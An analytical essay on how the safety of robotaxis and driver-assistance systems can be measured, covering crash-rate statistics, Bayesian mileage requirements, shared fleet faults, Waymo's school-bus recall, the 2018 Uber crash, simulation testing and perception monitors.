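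Waymo has also studied the question by simulating its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging for crashes caused by human error, but the set contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't include one that only a neural network would cause.

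### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla publishes a figure that sounds far more impressive, but for a different kind of system. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) quotes Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, who told the US Senate in February 2026 that cars using Tesla's FSD (Supervised) drive 5.1 million miles on average before a major collision, compared with an American average of 699,000. Because Tesla requires the driver to supervise the system actively, the figure describes the car and driver together, not the software alone.

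A rate of one major collision every 5.1 million miles with a driver supervising doesn't show how safe the software is alone, because the rate also depends on how many of its errors drivers catch. If drivers catch 99% of the errors that would otherwise cause a major collision, the software alone would have one every 51,000 miles, far more often than the average driver. If they catch only half, it would have one every 2.55 million miles. Drivers can also choose to use the system where driving is easy, which would lower its crash rate.

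NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four collisions in poor visibility involving cars with the system. Those crashes could reveal more about Tesla's perception than the average crash rate does, because they share a condition in which cameras might fail. In January 2026, Tesla began offering rides without safety monitors in Austin, which could eventually produce a separate crash record for driverless operation. That month, an IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was not yet enough data to draw any conclusions about Tesla's robotaxis.

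Waymo's record also reflects some human help. Its cars can ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations, and outsiders don't know how often this prevents a crash. But nobody sits in the car ready to brake when it makes a sudden error.

### Data that would settle the rate

The companies already have some of the missing information. Teoh and colleagues want every operator to report its monthly mileage by location, separating driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want a single record for each crash, the injury scale that police use, a standard way to describe damage, and a ban on redacting entire crash descriptions. IIHS president David Harkey considers the current federal reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of these services.

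Mileage broken down by speed limit, hour and light would resolve the questions about slow roads and darkness. A breakdown by occupancy would show how much the empty cars matter. Since the pooled record includes many software versions, researchers could use each version's mileage to check whether the rate has changed.

The comparison also needs better data on human drivers. The best source would be human-driven taxis with cameras and impact sensors, because they could record every knock, whether or not the driver reported it, and would work the same streets at the same hours as the robotaxis. Waymo points out that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for such drivers across a wide range of crash severities. If a ride-hailing company released this data, it would largely remove differences in reporting and location from the comparison. At about 200 million miles a year, Waymo's cars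 would have about 43 serious-injury crashes annually if they matched the company's current human benchmark, and about two if their present rate holds. One year would be enough to distinguish those rates, but it would include only about four fatal crashes even at the human rate, so comparing death rates would take longer.

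## Whether a good record holds for new software, new places and shared faults

A crash rate is an average over everything a fleet has met on the road. If $w_j$ is the share of miles in situation $j$ and $r_j$ is how often the current software crashes there, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_j w_j r_j$$

Waymo's record predicts next year's crashes only if the $r_j$ and $w_j$ stay about the same. New software changes the $r_j$, while new cities, new kinds of road and heavier traffic change the $w_j$ and may add situations that had no miles before. For example, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, but the company's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. An average can also miss the risk of a rare event that affects many cars on the same day, because years may pass without one.

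### What a clean record adds to earlier evidence

Engineers may have reasons to trust a car before it has any record, such as a simple backup braking program that they have checked thoroughly. RAND's requirement of 275 million miles without a death does not account for such reasons. Bayesian statistics can, because an assessor starts by giving a probability to each possible death rate (the prior) and then updates those probabilities as the car is driven. But nobody has a justified opinion about every possible rate, and when a test produces few deaths or none, the parts of the prior that the assessor made up can determine the result.

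Zhao, Robu and colleagues proposed a way round this, called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal $\epsilon$, and a floor that the rate can't go below, because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect. The assessor then observes $n$ miles with $k$ deaths.

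Many priors fit those two beliefs. The method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claim that the death rate is at most $p$, so the assessor's real confidence can't be lower. With no deaths, the worst case puts the whole of $\theta$ exactly at the goal and all the remaining probability just above $p$, where the test has most difficulty ruling it out. The confidence is then at least

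$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

To reach confidence $c$, the car therefore needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human death rate that RAND had used, the goal at a hundredth of that, and $c$ at 95%. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles. One who was only 10% sure would need 476 million. By the same formula, someone with an even 50% belief would need about 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure.

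Good engineering evidence can cut the driving needed by three quarters, but only if the 90% is justified. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however many failure-free miles the system drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe one.

A single death changes the result greatly. The worst case then puts the probability $\theta$ at the floor, the lowest death rate assumed possible, because a car that safe would almost never kill anyone and the death is strong evidence against it being that safe. With a 90% prior and the floor of one death per $10^{15}$ miles that Zhao and colleagues used, their theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles. Raising the floor to one per $10^{12}$ miles reduces this to about 920 million. It is uncomfortable that the required mileage depends so much on a guess about how safe a perfect car could be.

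The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that what happens in one mile doesn't affect any other. Zhao and colleagues accept that updates break the first assumption. They suggest it might still roughly hold if a simple safety system, separate from the learned parts, catches most dangerous errors whichever network is running. But a retrained network makes different errors, and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

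### From one software version to the next

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that road testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, so each new version needs some road testing of its own.

One Waymo release shows how much evidence can be collected on a single software version. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company deployed the release widely in mid-September 2025 and replaced it between 5 and 17 November. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025), so the release probably drove about 16 million miles. At the rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance and Waymo's cars about 11. Two months is therefore long enough to check that a new version hasn't lost most of Waymo's advantage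 over human drivers in injuries, but far too short to check deaths, even for the assessor who needs only 69 million miles.

Another option is to forecast from the trend across versions. Zhao and colleagues fitted several trend models to 51 months of Waymo's data on disengagements, which are occasions when a test driver takes over from the system, and found the forecasts useful for planning tests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety decisions on such forecasts. As a system improves, its test drivers may trust it more and watch it less, so takeovers can become rarer partly because drivers miss moments when they should take over. Even if versions have been improving, the next release may be worse.

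The 2020 paper instead starts with beliefs about the old and new versions together, including how their failure rates are related. The same approach works when an unchanged car moves to a new environment, such as one the assessor believes is less demanding. A simple bound shows how confidence in the old version can carry over to the new one. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old version is at least as safe as human drivers, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so before the new version has driven a mile, she can be at least 85% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

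These doubts accumulate, so ten updates in a row, each with a 1% doubt, would also lower 95% confidence to 85% unless new miles made up the loss. After seeing the old version's record, the assessor must also still believe that the new version is no worse. An excellent record can make her more confident in the old version but less confident that the new one is as good, because a better version is harder to match.

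### What one city says about another

Insurers face this problem when they must price insurance for robotaxis in a new city before any have crashed there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, by Doyeon Jang, treats each software release as a change in the risk being insured. Jang used 648 crashes that Waymo reported in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. The counts include minor crashes, so the crash rates are much higher than the injury rates.

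Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles, San Francisco 7.0, Los Angeles 7.2 and Austin 10.2. Predicting each city's crashes from the combined rate of the other three would have given about 345 for Phoenix, which had 134, and 38 for Austin, which had 74. Part of the Austin gap may be due to how Jang divided the mileage, which was by each city's share of Waymo's total since it began. Austin, where Waymo started more recently, probably had a larger share of the recent miles.

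Jang's model multiplies a baseline rate by factors for the roads and weather, the city, the software version and the combination of city and version. For a new city, it draws on existing cities according to how similar they are, and it learns similarity from street maps, census data and records of fatal crashes. In the model, Boston was most similar to San Francisco, and Denver was most similar to Austin and Phoenix.

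| New city | Median forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

The top of the Miami range is about 250 times the bottom, so the forecast is compatible with almost any price. The medians also look too low, since the lowest rate in any existing city was 2.9. They probably leave out the effect of the software version in use, which Jang estimates multiplies the rate by about six. Including it would raise Boston's median to about 7, close to San Francisco's observed rate. But the factor of six is doubtful, because Waymo doesn't publish mileage by version, and a version with few crashes may have driven less.

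Jang also tested the model by predicting each city's crash rate from the other three cities. Assuming one rate for every city did far worse than letting the rates differ. Using the similarity between cities did no better than ignoring it, and Jang's simulations suggest that about twelve cities would be needed to tell whether it helps. Nobody yet knows whether a city that resembles San Francisco on a map will also have its crash rate.

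A self-driving car's advantage over human drivers may carry over to a new city better than its crash rate does, because crowded streets are harder for people too. In the IIHS study, the advantage appeared in all three cities with enough miles to judge, but its size varied widely. That is a reason to expect some benefit in a fourth city, though the amount is uncertain.

### Faults that every car shares

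Imagine a fleet that averages ten crashes a year, all independent of one another. Another fleet has no crashes in a normal year, but a fault in its software has a 1% chance each year of causing 1,000. It too averages ten crashes a year. The chance that the faulty fleet has 20 clean years in a row is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

The fleet with independent crashes would average 200 crashes over the same period, and its chance of a clean year is about one in 22,000. Anyone comparing the two records would therefore probably choose the faulty fleet and think the decision easy.

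Waiting for more data doesn't solve this, because it would take 298 years without the disaster to show with 95% confidence that its yearly chance was below 1%. Adding cars wouldn't shorten the wait if the trigger came from outside the cars, like a power cut or a particular date. A fleet five times as large goes through the same number of power cuts, with five times as many cars at risk in each.

Shared faults also make a crash count less precise. With 100 independent crashes, chance makes the rate uncertain by about plus or minus 20%. If the crashes came in batches of ten, the same 100 would provide only as much information as ten independent crashes, and the uncertainty would be about 60%. Waymo's past crashes don't seem to have come in batches, since most involved other people's mistakes at different times and places, but the concern is about faults that haven't yet been triggered.

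How bad a shared fault becomes depends largely on how quickly the operator stops the fleet. Suppose a fault gives each of 4,000 cars a 1% chance of crashing every hour. About 40 would crash if the operator stopped them all after an hour, and more than 850 if it took a day. A disaster with 1,000 crashes therefore requires both a dangerous fault and an operator who doesn't notice or can't act, unless the fault makes many cars crash within seconds.

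No robotaxi fleet is known to have had such a disaster, but smaller failures of the same kind have happened. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. Waymo said that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because of the unusual angle between the two trucks, and it recalled the software. Two human drivers might also misjudge a badly towed truck, but not because of a fault in shared software. The damage was limited mainly because few Waymo cars met that truck.

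The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 affected many more cars. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis stalled in streets across the city. Waymo said afterwards that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that the outage caused a backlog of these requests. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, cited the blocked streets when he criticised the company for not being more open with its data.

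The remote staff were there for safety, but in this case they were a shared weakness. If 1,000 cars each need a minute of help at random times during a day, one person could answer most of them promptly. The company needs 100 people if all the requests arrive within ten minutes. This problem doesn't show up on ordinary days, because the requests hardly ever coincide.

Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded roads and construction zones also involve conditions that can affect many cars at once. A storm can flood several streets in the same hour, and every car on a freeway route passes the same closed lane. Eleven incursions in under six weeks are what one would expect if every car has the same difficulty with a common sight.

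### The school bus recall

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so in 2025. The company then identified a cause and changed its software, so the case is a rare public test of whether a company's explanation for a failure was right.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street, stopped beside a school bus, and then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta. In NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway, its lights and stop sign weren't visible from there, and the car kept a safe distance from the children.

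The recall report gives a different cause for the wider problem. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no trouble with school buses until the release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a bus as obstructing it, and the car could drive on. The design rule and the new prediction software could cause this failure together even if neither was faulty alone. All 3,067 cars had the fault, but a crash rate would not have shown it because it led to no collisions.

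Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into an increase in such events. On 30 October the company decided to issue new software before its next regular release, and it reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December.

This was a very good explanation by the standards of learned software, because it identified the condition, the mechanism and the release that introduced the fault. But even then, it fitted some of the violations poorly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had counted six violations since May, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the schools in Austin and Atlanta had together counted 25 violations by 20 November. Some of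 the difference may be violations that did not lead to citations.

Austin's school district counted 19 of those violations, about 1.5 a week since the school year began. The district's lawyers wrote to Waymo on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), to complain that five had come after Waymo wrote on 5 November to say it had updated the software. One car had driven past a bus while a student was still in the road. These five don't prove that the update failed, because it didn't reach every car until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

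School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* puts the district's count of violations at 24 in mid-January, five more than in November. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, that is roughly one a week. The old rate would have produced seven or eight in the same time, but even at that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Austin's figures at that point showed little sign that the update had worked, though the number of Waymo cars on the road may have grown.

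One of the five, on 12 January, had a cause that the recall report doesn't mention. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, which had its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human-driven vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo was waiting.

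The software correctly stopped the car, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. Still, the car needed human help with something that should have been plain, which suggests that recognising the bus's signals was part of the problem. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo as saying it had worked with the district to collect data on different light patterns. So "passing a stopped school bus" may have covered at least two failure classes with the same result, and correcting the software's tendency to avoid blocking a bus would have fixed only one. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote staff.

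On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. The agency says most of the incidents identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025, but gives no numbers. The later incidents must include many that the two school districts hadn't publicly counted by January, because most of the ones they had counted came before the fix. The query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of Waymo's fleet according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*.

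NHTSA opened this query to assess the remedy and find out what caused the later incidents, and it has not concluded that the remedy was inadequate. Most of the incidents could also have occurred after the fix even if it greatly reduced their rate, because the period after it was longer and the fleet drove much more. Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, compared with about 16 million while the faulty release was on the road. If, say, 20 incidents happened over those 16 million miles and 30 over the next 110 million, the rate per mile would have fallen by nearly 80%.

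Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, The Straits Times reports. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports at least one more violation in Austin that month, on the 25th. If Waymo's statement is right, it is good evidence of improvement. A fleet still passing one bus a week in Austin would almost certainly have received a citation in the about 20 school weeks between April and early November, assuming that the buses' cameras were still running and the police were still acting on the footage.

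But a quiet period that began in March or April doesn't show that the November fix worked. Waymo may have changed the software again, retrained its remote staff, or done something else. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judged that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report one to two years after its investigation began in January 2026, so an official account of the causes may not appear until 2027 or later.

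### One fix for every car

Shared software spreads a fault to every car, but it also lets a company correct the fault in every car. Waymo's school bus update was in all its cars 18 days after the company decided on it, including cars in cities where nobody had yet seen the problem. Human drivers can't all be corrected at once. If the police fined all five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January, other drivers in Austin would still do the same the next morning.

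Over many years, fleet-wide fixes could matter more than any single fault. If the fixes hold, each one removes a way for the fleet to fail, and cars built later start with all of them. New human drivers get no such benefit from other people's crashes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that after the NTSB opened its investigation, Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true even if the first fix was incomplete.

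Yet the fault had also arrived in an update. Releasing software gradually gives some protection, because a new fault then reaches only a few cars while engineers watch them. Waymo released the November correction this way. Gradual release works well for faults that show up within days, as one involving school buses should during term time, but it does little for faults that appear only during a blackout or a flood.

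### Checking fixes and forecasts

The most useful missing number in the school bus case is how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars became less likely to commit a violation when they met a bus or just met fewer buses. Waymo could count these encounters from its own recordings. The cameras on the buses provide an independent check, and because they also catch human drivers, a school district could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers on the same routes.

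That number makes a fix fairly easy to test. If a car has a 1% chance of passing a stopped bus, it has a 5% chance of getting through 298 encounters without doing so. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters in which no car passes the bus. A large fleet could probably collect those in a few weeks of the school term, so regulators could require this result before closing a recall, and again after any later release that changed how the cars predict or yield.

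Companies could test their claims about new places by publishing, before they enter a city, the rate of injury crashes they expect there, with a range, for a stated software version. If most results over the next dozen cities fell inside the ranges, a record from Phoenix or San Francisco would deserve much more weight elsewhere. If the ranges were narrow and results kept falling outside them, that would count against relying on the record elsewhere. So would ranges as wide as Jang's for Miami, since almost no result could contradict them.

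Shared faults need deliberate tests, because waiting for them to occur takes too long. An operator could simulate a citywide power cut, disconnect the remote staff during a trial, and measure how long it takes to bring every car to a safe stop. These tests would show how many cars an unforeseen fault could affect before someone intervened, though they wouldn't reveal the fault itself.

Following up every recall, not only the one that drew attention, would best show whether developers' explanations of failures are reliable. For each recall, the company would report the cause it had found, how often its cars met the same conditions in the following year, and how many failures recurred, with the cause of each. If nearly all diagnosed failures stayed fixed, a developer's explanation would be a good reason to expect fewer of them. If the same behaviour often returned with a different cause, regulators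 would do better to rely less on the explanation and more on encounters with those conditions in which the cars did not fail.

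## How failures of learned perception are found, sorted and bounded

Before a company can fix a failure, someone has to notice it and work out what went wrong. Waymo learned about its school bus problem from incidents on the road. Engineers can also look for failures before anyone gets hurt, by searching stored images, simulating traffic, testing cars on a track, or adding software that flags unreliable perception during a drive. Each method finds different failures and none finds all of them, but engineers can estimate how many remain.

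### Working back from a crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV and put an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data:

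| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
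| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane |

The car detected her from more than 100 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. But the system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the object's classification changed. After each change, it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for new positions to build up, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it, but she was walking across the lanes towards the car's path.

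The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The system was designed to brake hard after the delay only if that would prevent the collision. It calculated that it couldn't stop in time within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards where she had put her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

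When the delay began, the woman was about 22 metres ahead. Police found that the car could brake at about 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres. If the car had braked fully at once, it would have avoided her or hit her at a much lower speed.

The triggering condition was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a marked crossing. The mechanism was that the system kept changing its label for her and lost her tracking history, which hid her sideways movement. The design decisions included discarding that history, delaying the braking, not braking hard to soften a crash, not designing for people who cross away from marked crossings, and switching off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

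The NTSB's timeline lists the classifier's output at each moment, but not what in the lidar data made it keep changing. Uber could fix much of the problem without knowing the cause. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, so the system can detect that something is moving into the car's path even if it can't classify the object. Uber also allowed the system to brake as hard as its limits permit when a crash is unavoidable, and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on.

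The evidence for these fixes is encouraging but limited. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but this is the company's own claim about a crash its engineers had studied closely. Volvo simulated its own braking system with 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, but the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

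The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. An investigation like this can explain one failure in detail, but it can't show how common the failure is. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Such an investigation also begins only after something has gone wrong.

### Searching test images for weak spots

Developers can count a network's errors by running it on large existing collections of images in which people have labelled every object. But a list of 10,000 errors doesn't show which ones belong together. Slice discovery methods look for groups of similar images, or slices, on which a network does unusually badly. The software turns each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers, and then looks for clusters with many errors. An engineer then tries to identify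 what the images in each cluster have in common, such as cyclists in front of a hedge.

In 2022, Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues at Stanford tested whether such methods find real weak spots. They set up 1,235 problems with known weak spots, using photographs, medical images and time-series data such as brain recordings. Their method, Domino, correctly identified 36% of them, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Domino is therefore useful for suggesting failure classes, but because it missed nearly two thirds of the known weak spots, it can't show that a network has no others.

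People also have to interpret the clusters. In 2023, Nari Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon showed 15 people 40 clusters and asked them to work out where an object detector performed badly. The clusters helped somewhat more than a simple baseline, but people still had trouble forming the right hypothesis from them.

Some clusters of errors occur by chance. Suppose a network misses 5% of objects whatever the conditions, and the software examines 1,000 groups of 50 objects each. About 12 of those groups will contain at least seven misses, nearly three times the average of 2.5. Engineers can rule these clusters out by collecting new images of the same kind and checking whether the error rate stays high.

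Searching new images can't reveal failures in conditions that nobody thought to photograph. For example, if the collection contains no lowered tail-lifts, searching it won't show that the network misses them. Engineers also have to work out how often each weakness would lead to harm.

### Simulation that seeks out crashes

Simulated driving can estimate harm directly, but copying ordinary traffic would waste nearly all the computing time, because crashes are so rare. Researchers therefore make the other simulated vehicles behave dangerously much more often than real ones do, and then correct for it. This is called importance sampling. Over $n$ simulated miles, the estimated crash rate is

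$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if mile $i$ contains a crash and 0 if it doesn't, $p(x_i)$ is the probability of that mile's traffic on real roads, and $q(x_i)$ is its probability in the simulation. If a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 miles on real roads but once in 10 miles in the simulation, each simulated crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

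Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this method at the University of Michigan to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. They first checked the simulated traffic without Autoware, which produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Autoware then drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

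A separate test covered 14 basic skills, with 33 to 99 cases for each. Autoware ran every case three times and failed a skill if it collided even once. It passed six, including responding to traffic lights and to people on marked crossings, and failed the other eight. Of the eight, it crashed in fewer than 3% of the cases that required a left turn across oncoming traffic, but in 79% of the cases in which someone crossed the road away from a marked crossing.

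The simulation also revealed problems that Liu and colleagues had not set out to find. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path around a car that was edging in, and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, so a fixed set of test scenarios could easily have missed it. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also crashed repeatedly when it had the right of way, because it didn't slow for drivers who were clearly not going to yield. In a third case, it stopped in an intersection for a car facing a red light because its predictions didn't account for traffic lights, a limitation already listed in its manual.

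These results show that simulation can find unknown failures in planning and prediction, but they provide no evidence about learned perception. Liu and colleagues bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave Autoware the exact position of every object, including the people it hit as they crossed the road.

To test perception in the same way, engineers would have to simulate what the cameras, radar and lidar record. The network might react differently to simulated fog than to real fog, which would make the estimated crash rate wrong. The estimate also requires knowing how common each situation is on real roads. Researchers can measure that for cut-ins, of which Liu and colleagues had more than 11,000 recorded examples, but nobody has measured it for pedestrians in carnival costumes.

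### Tests on a track

Track tests use real light and real sensors. On the university's track, Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 against a dummy car that turned across its path and a dummy child that crossed the road, both mounted on low robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind, but a car that failed one such encounter in ten would still have about a 35% chance of passing all ten.

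Track tests are slow, so they are better for checking a suspected cause than for measuring a rate. Engineers can repeat the same encounter and change one thing at a time. To tell whether bad labels or an overactive filter caused the earlier tail-lift strikes, they could park a car transporter with its ramps down and put up a barrier arm nearby. If the car detects the arm but not the ramps, bad labels are the more likely cause, whereas detecting the ramps but not the arm would suggest the filter.

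### Monitors that flag unreliable perception

Some failures will get past all of this testing, so a car can also run a monitor, a program that flags moments during driving when perception may be wrong. The car can then slow down, rely on another sensor or warn a driver.

How hard it is to catch an error depends on the kind of error. Ferreira and colleagues explain that a backup sensor may help when fog or a faulty camera degrades an image. It won't help with an overturned truck, because the image is clear and only the truck's position is unfamiliar. If a network has learned no category that includes dogs, any label it gives a dog will be wrong. When a network gets an ordinary image wrong, a monitor has nothing unusual to detect.

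Salvi and colleagues built a monitor that explains errors by operating condition, using the readable rules described earlier. They trained it using about 6,100 road photographs and a publicly available object detector. The monitor sorted the conditions into ten groups and marked two as unreliable. Both were city streets with particular levels of brightness and contrast, one on clear nights and the other on overcast days.

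The readable monitor was poor at catching individual errors. Salvi and colleagues excluded the two unreliable groups and compared five monitors on new images from the remaining conditions. Theirs caught none of the hazardous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. A monitor that guessed at random caught about 40% of them. One based on a neural network caught about 85%, but it also rejected good results in 77% of the images, so a car that relied on it would hardly be able to drive. The readable monitor rejected good results in only 3% of the images.

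According to the paper's abstract, its monitor increased safety more than other monitors did, but the paper's results show the smallest increase of the five. Salvi and colleagues argue that little was left to gain after they had excluded the unreliable conditions. That isn't convincing, because the detector still missed something in at least four in ten of the remaining images, and their monitor caught only about 4% of those errors. The comparison on hazardous errors is less certain, since the test contained only about a dozen. Still, a monitor can evidently identify the conditions in which a network tends to fail without being able to detect failures as they happen.

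False alarms would be a problem even for a much better monitor. Suppose one moment in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 90% of these errors but raises an alarm in 1% of the other moments. Only about one alarm in 110 would be real. If the car braked hard at every alarm, it would often stop for no reason in front of other traffic. Uber added the one-second delay to avoid this.

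### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), has a monitor that is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded the cameras' view and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its 2024 investigation of the system's crashes in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, a step that often comes just before a recall. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and followed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

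In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until just before impact. These failures occur in the same conditions but may need different fixes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Tesla updated the monitor after the fatal crash, but that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

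The system has to recognise fog itself and warn the driver before any obstacle appears, because a warning about the obstacle may come too late. At 65 mph, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 0.774 g needs about 85 metres to stop. If fog prevents the cameras from detecting a stopped car until it is 60 metres away, even an immediate warning leaves the driver too little distance to stop.

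NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, asks for information that could show whether the system does this. NHTSA asks in which conditions the system keeps driving, in which it hands over to the driver, and which it can't recognise. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise each condition and alert the driver, and how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA leaves out ordinary rain and darkness on the grounds that wipers and headlights can deal with them.

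Engineers could check answers to these questions on a track without knowing how the network represents fog, but they would still not know how often the system crashes in fog compared with clear weather. The letter asks Tesla for mileage by month, model and driving mode, but not by visibility. The number of crashes is also uncertain. NHTSA, quoted by Jalopnik, says that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led the company to underreport crashes.

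NHTSA is also looking at Tesla's 2021 decision to stop using radar, which fog and glare affect much less than they affect cameras. In the letter, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks may show what the company understood about the limits of relying on cameras alone. The investigation was still open in October 2026.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

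All these methods add to a list of known failure classes. To estimate what the list is missing, engineers can borrow a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking, and which ecologists now use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If $N$ is the number of failures recorded and $N_1$ is the number of classes that have occurred exactly once, then

$$P(\text{next failure belongs to a new class}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

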